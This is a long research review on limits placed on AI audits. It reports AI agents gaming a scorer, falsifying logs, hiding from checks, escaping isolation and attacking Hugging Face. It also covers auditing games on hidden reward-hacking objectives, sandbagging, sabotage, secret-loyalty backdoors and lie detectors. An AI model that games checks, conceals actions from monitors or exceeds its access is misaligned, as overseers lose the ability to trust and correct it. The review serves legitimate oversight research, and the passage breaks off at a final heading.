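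The loan example shows why prior knowledge is so valuable to an overseer who can't ask follow-up questions. Suppose the overseer learns that the change comes at one of eight neighbouring levels, 501 to 508. This cuts the number of questions needed from 1,023 to 7 if the list is fixed in advance, but only from 10 to 3 if the overseer can choose each question after seeing the previous answer.

However, the overseer with the fixed list depends more on that knowledge being right. If the change comes at level 700, the model will reject all seven test applications, and the overseer will wrongly conclude that the change comes at level 508. Testing level 508 as well would expose the mistake, but the overseer still could not find the right level without follow-up questions.

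Overseers can learn only so much about a model from other models' failures. Khairy and colleagues took questions that one model had failed and tested them on other models from the same company. The weaker models failed 51% to 54% of the questions that GPT-5.2 had failed, but GPT-5.2 failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that weaker models had failed. A fixed list of questions based on older models' failures is therefore likely to miss many of the faults in a stronger new model.

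### The costs of adaptive questioning

It is hard to compare two models that answered different questions. Khairy and colleagues found faulty answers to 5.2% of the questions they put to GPT-5.2 and 15.3% of those they put to the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but the search had chosen different questions for each model. These figures also don't estimate how often users would receive a faulty answer, because the search looked for difficult questions.

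Giving every model the questions the search found doesn't fully solve this. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 48% of them and GPT-4.1 failed 58%. But the search had picked many of those questions because GPT-4.1 failed them, and none because DeepSeek did, so the comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1.

An adaptive search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. By Kaur's measure, the result is strong evidence only if the search would probably have succeeded against a riskier model, and that probability is difficult to estimate when the questions differ between searches.

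One compromise is to fix the starting point and leave the follow-ups open. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions short and had an AI auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered each session towards one of three narrow scenarios. In one, the agent could not upload its work with its own password but came across a colleague's.

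Because every model started from the same sessions, Lim and Neo could compare them directly. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's password most often, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around the protection on a locked file, and Kimi K3 most often treated questions as instructions to change something. Fixing the scenarios made the results less variable, but an auditor who uses only these three won't discover other kinds of overreach.

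Follow-ups can also mislead an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had held with the same models using a preset list of scenarios. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

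Many of Petri's scenarios involved opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked about a third as many questions as usual, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Almost no agent without the summaries raised self-preservation.

Badly made questions also mislead the questioner. Chen and colleagues had a panel of other models check each question before the opponent saw it. The panel rejected 30.0% of the questions written by Claude Opus 4.6, often because the answer marked as correct did not follow from the working given for it. Without this check, a questioner could treat a flaw in its own question as a weakness in the other model and keep testing for that weakness.

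The last problem arises when people reuse a test. A developer who gets a score, changes the model and submits it again is adapting to the test questions. After enough attempts, the best score may owe more to the particular questions than to improvement in the model. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the number of test questions needed for accurate scores grows in proportion to log k if a developer chooses k models beforehand, but can grow in proportion to √k if each model depends on earlier scores. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 and √k by 10.

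In practice, reuse has often done less harm than this suggests. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than the worst-case theory predicts. This may be because developers respond mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about the test questions.

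This protection may be weaker when a test reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on four benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. The attacker combined two existing models in many random ways and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmark revealed only new overall records, an average of 49% of trials produced a final entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When it revealed separate task scores for every submission that no earlier one had outdone, the average was 95%. The attacks were deliberate, and it is unclear how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

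### When the feedback is biased

Adaptive questioning also depends on someone judging the answers correctly. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes a learner that asks people which of two actions is better. It must work out which of two situations it is in, because the situations call for different actions on a share α of inputs. On those inputs, people's judgements lean slightly one way in one situation (with probability ½ + ε) and the opposite way in the other (½ − ε). On all other inputs, their judgements are no better than a coin toss.

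Inputs arrive at random, and the learner decides whether to ask about each one. Let γ be the average loss from acting as though it were in the wrong situation. Gaikwad proves that after n inputs, the expected loss in the worse case is at least

(γ / 4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

The number κ measures how much one judgement on an affected input can reveal. If 1% of inputs are affected and ε is 0.1, the learner may still lose at least 23% of γ after 100 inputs and 11% after 1,000. After 10,000 inputs, the guaranteed loss is less than 0.01% of γ.

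The result holds no matter how well the learner chooses when to ask, because skipping uninformative inputs doesn't make informative ones arrive more often.

With the same numbers, about 230 judgements on affected inputs would bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ. If inputs arrived at random, the learner would need about 23,000 of them to get 230 affected ones. An overseer who knew which kind of input was affected, and could write questions of that kind, would need only the 230. Gaikwad describes experiments to test these ideas but gives no results from them.

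An overseer could be worse off than the formula suggests. Suppose action A is better in one situation and action B is better in another, but people slightly prefer A in both. The overseer would get the same judgements in both situations, so neither more questions nor a list of the affected inputs would reveal which action was better. The overseer would need a judge without that bias, or a way to find out what happens after each action.

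## Questions agreed with the developer: the 2026 Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of the AI agents being tested began working together without permission, escaped the environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted this on July 21. Eight days later, it agreed to let outside investigators examine how the agents had behaved. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance.

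The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on August 26. The same day, OpenAI published its own technical report, which covers a longer period and several subjects outside the investigators' agreement. Comparing the two reports therefore shows much of what the agreed questions left out.

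### The seven questions

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and an automated scorer decides whether it has passed. METR agreed to answer these questions about the incident:

| Agreed question | METR's answer in brief |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only under test or not meant for release? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
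| 2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with instructions to use only the specified weakness |
| 3. What were the key actions, in order? | Agents set up a message board on July 8, began attacking Hugging Face on July 11 and had mostly stopped by July 13 |
| 4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change? | Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it |
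| 5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from automated checks and rarely from people |
| 6. Did they collaborate significantly? | Yes, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| 7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

The first six questions resembled items on a list that METR had published for investigating such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh. METR's list also included questions about whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned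 fixes.

OpenAI told METR that it chose June 26 as the first date in scope because that day a model first gained administrator access to the internal software service that agents were using to exchange messages. It chose July 13 as the last date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. But nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the scope as July 7 to 13.

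The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the service that day had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old copy's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI gave the investigators the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, along with the messages and files from the main message board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It valued that use at about $400,000.

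The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. This ruled out experiments like the UK AI Security Institute's replays with Mythos 5. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Without rerunning the model, the investigators couldn't find out whether it would have stopped if the task had been possible or its peers had not taken part.

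The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which made a great difference. The original plan was a single visit of about two days. They started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 when they asked for broader data. OpenAI supplied the complete message board late on the final day. The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

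OpenAI had chosen the investigators' transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages to check how complete those transcripts were. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI later traced six, and its larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

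For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts. The investigators took another sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in this larger set.

The extra data led to two discoveries that a report written after the first visit would not have included. An earlier search for deception had not revealed that agents were falsifying parts of the record of their own actions. When the investigators followed up the results of that search on the third visit, they found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests, though they warned that they might have missed subtler ones. They also learned that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

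The three investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their answers about reasoning and concealment are therefore less certain than their finding that the agents collaborated, which the messages show directly.

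### Before June 26

According to OpenAI, agents first left a file on the internal service on April 20 and first used it to leave a message for other agents on May 12. By May 26 they were using it to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

The agents' collaboration in July may have been less spontaneous than it looks from the messages METR quotes, in which agents wrote excitedly about finding one another on the message board. The research model had trained during the period when agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels like this during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

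OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create message boards since at least May. But the investigators could not examine the training, so they could not tell whether the agents had worked out the idea in July or learned it earlier. They also could not judge whether changes to training would remove the behavior.

Suppose the incident happened either because impossible tasks and long running times pushed the agents into unusual behaviour, or because training had taught the model to break rules whenever it got stuck. The transcripts from July 7 to 13 would look much the same under either explanation, so they do little to show which is correct. Evidence from training or from unrelated tasks could be more useful.

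OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario", but it provides some evidence for the second explanation. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the underlying computer to change the time, and training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

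The seventh question covered only the test. METR had good reason to answer yes. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But the agreement included no equivalent question about training, so someone who read only METR's report might blame the test too much. OpenAI did acknowledge that training played a role, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how large that role was.

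### After July 13

On July 19, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI's timeline, they read 956 stored secrets, such as keys for other systems. Some of these agents ran on another internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time. METR's answer that two models took part is therefore right for the attack on Hugging Face but incomplete for the wider incident. The investigators could not conclude how far the agents got inside OpenAI or whether they behaved differently there.

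OpenAI says that the agents' actions against its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Leaving out the later events still weakened the evidence about the earlier ones. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but it had no transcripts from July 19 to check this.

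### OpenAI's safeguards and decisions

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

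The alert fell within the agreed dates, but the agreement excluded safeguards from the investigation. The investigators therefore could not determine why staff let the test continue, or whether stopping it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It did not further explain the June 27 decision.

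Many readers wanted to know more about decisions like this. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decision-making and safety culture. thezvi thought the investigators' findings were far more revealing, but their mandate didn't cover those subjects. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigations of this kind to cover which safeguards were active.

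OpenAI also reported that, in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they were given the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product. It said that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's report came out at the same time but provides no independent support for these results, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

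No one reconciled the reports where they seem to conflict, either. OpenAI wrote that it saw attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs, but readers can't tell from the reports.

### Other targets and other circumstances

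The agreement also kept the investigators from establishing how many organisations the agents had harmed. They could look at targets that served as steps towards Hugging Face, but not at unrelated ones. Only OpenAI's report covers the full extent of the breach. It describes some further third parties, including an unnamed company whose customer's account the agents used to store stolen data.

The agreement also meant that METR could not examine whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern. METR had reason to suspect that it was. The Decoder reports that in an earlier study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

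The transcripts provide only hints about whether the agents would have done something worse. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but it continued the attack in other ways. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulative. To find out how firm these limits were, the investigators would have needed to put the model in situations where crossing them was easier or more rewarding.

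They also couldn't conclude whether the research model had passed its habits on to other models, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI wrote that on July 25 it also stopped training and running "derivative models", so at least some other models had been built on the research model.

### Redactions and the complaint about scope

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the investigators' private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators noted these changes in the text and wrote at the front of the report that "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was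 important to our conclusions."

Critics did not think this made the investigation independent. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept control over what the report could reveal. Some added that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to take part in future investigations. Several wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access government agencies have after a plane crash.

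METR partly accepted the point about goodwill. It wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data on request, and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

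The statement about redactions gives good reason to doubt that OpenAI cut the most damaging findings, and the published report contains plenty of damaging ones. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, and none of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a person. METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, but they were clearly free to contradict OpenAI on the subjects they covered.

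The statement doesn't answer the complaint about scope, because the scope determined what the investigators looked into before there was a draft to redact. Even with no redactions by OpenAI, the report would have had no findings on why staff let the test continue on June 27. The words "our conclusions" also refer to conclusions about the seven agreed questions, so information about the June 27 decision could be extremely important to the public without being important to those conclusions.

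OpenAI had some legitimate reasons to keep the scope narrow. Its own investigation was still under way, and three people needed all six days to understand one week of the agents' activity. If they had also examined training and safeguards, they would probably have understood the attack less well. These reasons justify giving one small team a limited task, but not leaving everything else to OpenAI, which could have asked a second team to examine the rest or let the first team continue later.

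### Agreements announced since

Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison suggests that METR will largely choose its own questions as it learns more, instead of working through a list agreed beforehand. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

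In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so the company still helps decide the questions. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If OpenAI's staff again decided to let a test continue after an alert, an assessor could investigate that decision only if the agreed scope covered it. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably start asking about a similar decision as soon as they heard of it.

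## Weighing a restriction and making up for what it hides

Agreements between developers and evaluators will probably always include some restrictions. To judge whether a particular restriction is worth having, an overseer needs to know how many degenerate responses it avoids, how much real use it excludes, how bad failures in that excluded use would be, and whether the developer also enforces the restriction on users.

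### Comparing the gain with the loss

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year. The airline's contract with outside testers excludes conversations longer than 50 messages, because about a third of them break down in testing. About 1% of customers' conversations are that long.

Leaving out long conversations saves the testers time. If they ran 300, about 100 would be unusable, and reading those at ten minutes each would waste about 17 hours. But the testers also learn nothing about how the chatbot behaves in 10,000 real conversations a year. How much this matters depends on what can go wrong. Repeating the baggage allowance wastes a customer's time, while canceling the wrong ticket can strand a family abroad.

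If the airline's software ended every conversation after 50 messages, the restriction would be matched. The testers would lose nothing by it, so even a small saving of time would justify it. Without that cut-off, finding out about 10,000 conversations is well worth 17 hours of reading.

### What 300 tests are worth

Suppose the testers run 10,000 short conversations, chosen in proportion to real use, and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in short conversations is below 0.03%. Short conversations make up 99% of real use, and in the worst case every long one fails, so the limit on the overall failure rate is

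0.99 × 0.03% + 1% ≈ 1.03%.

Now suppose the testers use 300 of the 10,000 tests for long conversations, also chosen in proportion to real use, and again find no failures. The 9,700 short conversations put the failure rate for short ones below 0.031%, and the 300 long conversations put the rate for long ones below 1%. The overall limit becomes

0.99 × 0.031% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.04%.

In a year of a million conversations, the worst case falls from about 10,300 failures to about 400.

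The two limits in the second calculation each have 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, and their joint confidence is at least 90%. Testers who want 95% joint confidence can calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which gives an overall limit of 0.05%.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few tests:

| Long conversations tested | Contribution of short conversations | Contribution of long conversations | Overall limit |
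|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 30 | 0.030% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 300 | 0.031% | 0.01% | 0.041% |
| 900 | 0.033% | 0.003% | 0.036% |

The best number of long tests is about 900 if all failures are equally bad. It rises to about 4,150 if the airline considers a failure in a long conversation 50 times as bad as one in a short conversation. When each failure in a long conversation counts as 50, the limit falls from 0.53% with 300 long tests to 0.09% with 4,150.

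### When a third of the responses are unusable

If 100 of the 300 long conversations break down and the other 200 are clean, the limit depends on why the 100 broke down.

The test itself may be at fault, for example if the program that plays the customer starts repeating itself. If this has nothing to do with how the chatbot would have behaved, the testers can discard those conversations. From the 200 clean ones, they can estimate that the failure rate is below 1.5% in long conversations and below about 0.05% overall. Running 150 more long conversations should bring the number of usable ones back to 300.

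If the testers can't tell what caused the breakdowns, the cautious choice is to count all 100 as failures. With 100 failures in 300 tests, the failure rate in long conversations could be as high as about 38%, and the overall limit rises to 0.41%. That is ten times the limit from 300 clean tests, but less than half the limit with no long tests.

The chatbot itself may also be causing the breakdowns. If the same thing would happen with real customers, it would affect about 3,300 conversations a year. The responses that seemed to justify the restriction would then be the most important result of the testing.

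### What can replace a missing question

Sometimes the developer won't allow even 300 extra tests, so overseers have to look for other evidence. Goyal and colleagues measured the extent to which more queries, a larger auditing network and deeper access to the model can replace one another. They simulated three kinds of audit, repeating each combination of resources 64 times.

Two of the audits used small classifiers and looked for unequal treatment of two groups and for responses that a developer had substituted for the real ones. The third looked for lies in replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For substituted responses and lies, the score is the chance that the auditing network rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

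| Audit | More queries | Larger auditing network | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger networks | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Substituted responses | Score rises up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest networks | Score rises by about 0.19 |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 | Score rises by 0.13 with the first layer of activations, then by at most 0.01 per layer |

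An auditor that could see only the classifier's final predictions scored about 0.5 at detecting substituted responses, however many queries it made. For detecting lies, queries and access to activations could partly replace each other. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no activations, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 replies and one layer of activations. With both 3,000 replies and one layer, it was 0.98. The trade-off between replies and activations also varied by model, and for Mistral's model, more replies could make up for the missing activations.

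The lie detectors were much less reliable with unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues trained them on replies from models that had been told to deceive, then tested them on other lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, Llama's detector scored 0.49. More training data usually made this slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors became too specialised. An overseer limited to questions that produce one kind of lie could therefore build an excellent detector for that kind and still miss the others.

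### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, the fault was a hidden objective to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. For example, the model added film recommendations and needless decimal places because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to responses that contain them. It had also learned to conceal this objective.

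Sheshadri and colleagues report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. This is good evidence that wider access can reveal what queries miss, but only one team had to rely on queries. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because it is between teams that had both and a team that had neither.

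Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two unusual kinds of query, one that had the model write the user's next message and one that had it complete a description of an assistant behaving strangely. These had revealed information about the reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original game's model, but both rates were close to zero in the new one. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into patterns that people can often interpret, and found one pattern that was active when the model exploited the reward models' errors. They didn't run another game, so they don't know whether this pattern would have led a team to the objective.

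Later games had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team could query the models and examine their activations. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would have on average.

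The first team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which Mahran had proved possible, and this defeated the queries. Tools that read activations did better, but harmless quirks such as double negatives caused false alarms. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

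Queries did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated summaries and average scores had missed two of the three saboteurs, because a few very incriminating transcripts were lost among thousands of others.

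Most of the incriminating transcripts involved coding tasks. The saboteurs behaved much more normally on other work, and the researchers say auditors would struggle to identify them without the relevant kinds of task. A rule against coding tasks could therefore have prevented this success.

### Why the models' training matters

Results from such games depend on how the researchers created the fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that changing the training method or data affected how well tools detected a behaviour, even when the models showed the behaviour equally often. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested 19 such models and found that one tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

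*AuditBench* shows the same problem. Tools that read or changed a model's internals raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tools. We don't know which of these models most resembles one that developed a fault by accident.

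### When internal evidence adds something

Internal evidence, like an extra judge, helps only if it reveals a difference that the overseer's other sources miss. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, express this as a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Let D be the record of questions and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. For an ideal predictor,

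gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here, I is the information W provides about the answer beyond what D, V and X provide, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If W provides 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If W provides no additional information, it does not raise accuracy at all, however much internal detail it contains.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 720 small models that followed hidden rules, such as approving a request only when logging was off. An auditing agent saw ten examples and had to predict other decisions. When the models had learned to explain their rules honestly, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measured how strongly each part of the input affected the answer improved the agent's accuracy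 by 3 to 5 points. Other internal tools did not reliably help.

Real overseers can do worse with extra evidence, because they may not recognise when it is useless. One tool in *AuditBench* adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Even good tools for reading a model's internals may not reveal how it would answer a question nobody has asked. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studied mistakes that models had not been specially trained to make. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a small function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the function in only 1 of 30. None of the three activation-reading tools they tried helped another model predict the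 effects of such changes better than it could from the transcript alone.

This result is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' finding that activations help to detect lies, because their auditors judged replies they already had. An overseer with restricted questions often needs to predict replies to questions they can't ask, and the evidence that internals help with this is much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues could complete an investigation for about $1 to $2 by editing prompts and asking again. When that is possible, permission to ask is probably more useful than access to activations.

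When an overseer looks inside a model, the results also depend heavily on which questions the model is answering. In *AuditBench*, several tools read activations from 50 general questions. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped to find it, possibly because the 50 questions gave the model no reason to think it was talking to one of them. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model often wrote as someone who said they worked at Anthropic.

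By contrast, access to the internals added little in Liu and Yang's audits of medical models, which the auditor could already query freely.

### Training data and logs

Training data can reveal a fault even if nobody asks the question that triggers it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They tried five kinds of query, with 30 responses each. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Even auditors who knew the name had success rates of only 0% to 17%.

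Lamerton and Roger then had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were harmful when 12.5% of the data was harmful, and 1 of 3 when 3.125% was. These numbers are small, but one harmful example could be enough to start an investigation. However, an attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent, and reading the data won't help much if the rater and the overseer miss the same warning signs.

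Logs of real use can include questions that testers were not allowed to ask. After launch, the airline could give testers a random sample of 300 long conversations with customers. If the testers found no failures, they could put the failure rate in long conversations below 1%, as they could after running the tests themselves. But any failures would already have affected customers, and the result would apply only to that version of the chatbot. If somebody selects the logs in the same way as the permitted questions, the overseer will also miss the same things as before. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's original search for signs of a break-in missed most of the relevant activity.

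### A reserve of unrestricted tests

Overseers can ask for a fixed number of tests exempt from the restriction. In the airline example, this takes 3% of the testing budget, plus the time spent on unusable responses. The developer also gives up some control. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary queries to copy parts of a model's abilities or extract its training data, so the developer may want to cap the number of exempt tests and limit who can see the responses.

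The case for a reserve rests mainly on the calculation above, which works only if the tests are a random sample of the excluded part of real use. Testers who choose questions on suspicion may find more faults, but they can't use the rule of three. They could split the reserve, for example by choosing 200 conversations at random and using the other 100 to follow up anything odd. The 200 random conversations would keep the overall limit at about 0.05%.

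A reserve is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a fault appears in 1% of long conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it. The same sample could easily miss a loyalty to one politician. Lamerton and Roger suggest checking every plausible combination of a beneficiary and a trigger, but with 100 of each and 20 automated audits per combination, that would take 200,000 audits.

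### A separate team with wider permission

Sometimes an overseer should not see the excluded material, because it is confidential or might be manipulative. A second team could examine it and report any faults without passing on the material.

The time required varies greatly. Taylor and colleagues' second team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, and still misclassified three of them. Treutlein and colleagues' researcher needed only two hours for five models, after the automated auditor had finished. An overseer should expect to spend closer to the larger figure when a model may be hiding something.

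Developers may worry that a team with deeper access will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure facility.

The 2025 auditing game supports giving at least one team wider permission. The UK game shows that wider permission doesn't guarantee success. It also shows the danger of false alarms, since the investigating team accused all three honest models in the first phase. The second team should therefore practise on models with known faults and on models known to have none. It should also use different methods from the main team, or it may miss the same things.

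### A published list of exclusions

Casper and colleagues argue that people need to know the auditors' access and methods to interpret an audit properly. The same applies to excluded questions. A useful list of exclusions would give the reason for each one, the estimated share of real use it covers, and whether the developer enforces it on users. A reader could work out the 1.03% limit from "We did not test conversations of more than 50 messages, which make up about 1% of use", but not from "Testing was subject to agreed terms".

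The list is easy to write, but publishing it can do harm. Attackers would learn from it which parts of the system nobody has tested, and developers would learn which parts they could neglect without lowering their test results. Testers could publish the broad categories and give the details only to a regulator or to the second team.

None of these studies measures whether publishing exclusions makes systems safer, but publication does help outsiders judge an investigation. Because METR published the terms of its Hugging Face investigation, Goyal and colleagues could point out how limited it was. But readers who know what wasn't tested still don't know what those tests would have found, so a list of exclusions should accompany further tests where possible, not replace them.

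### Conditions that reopen the scope

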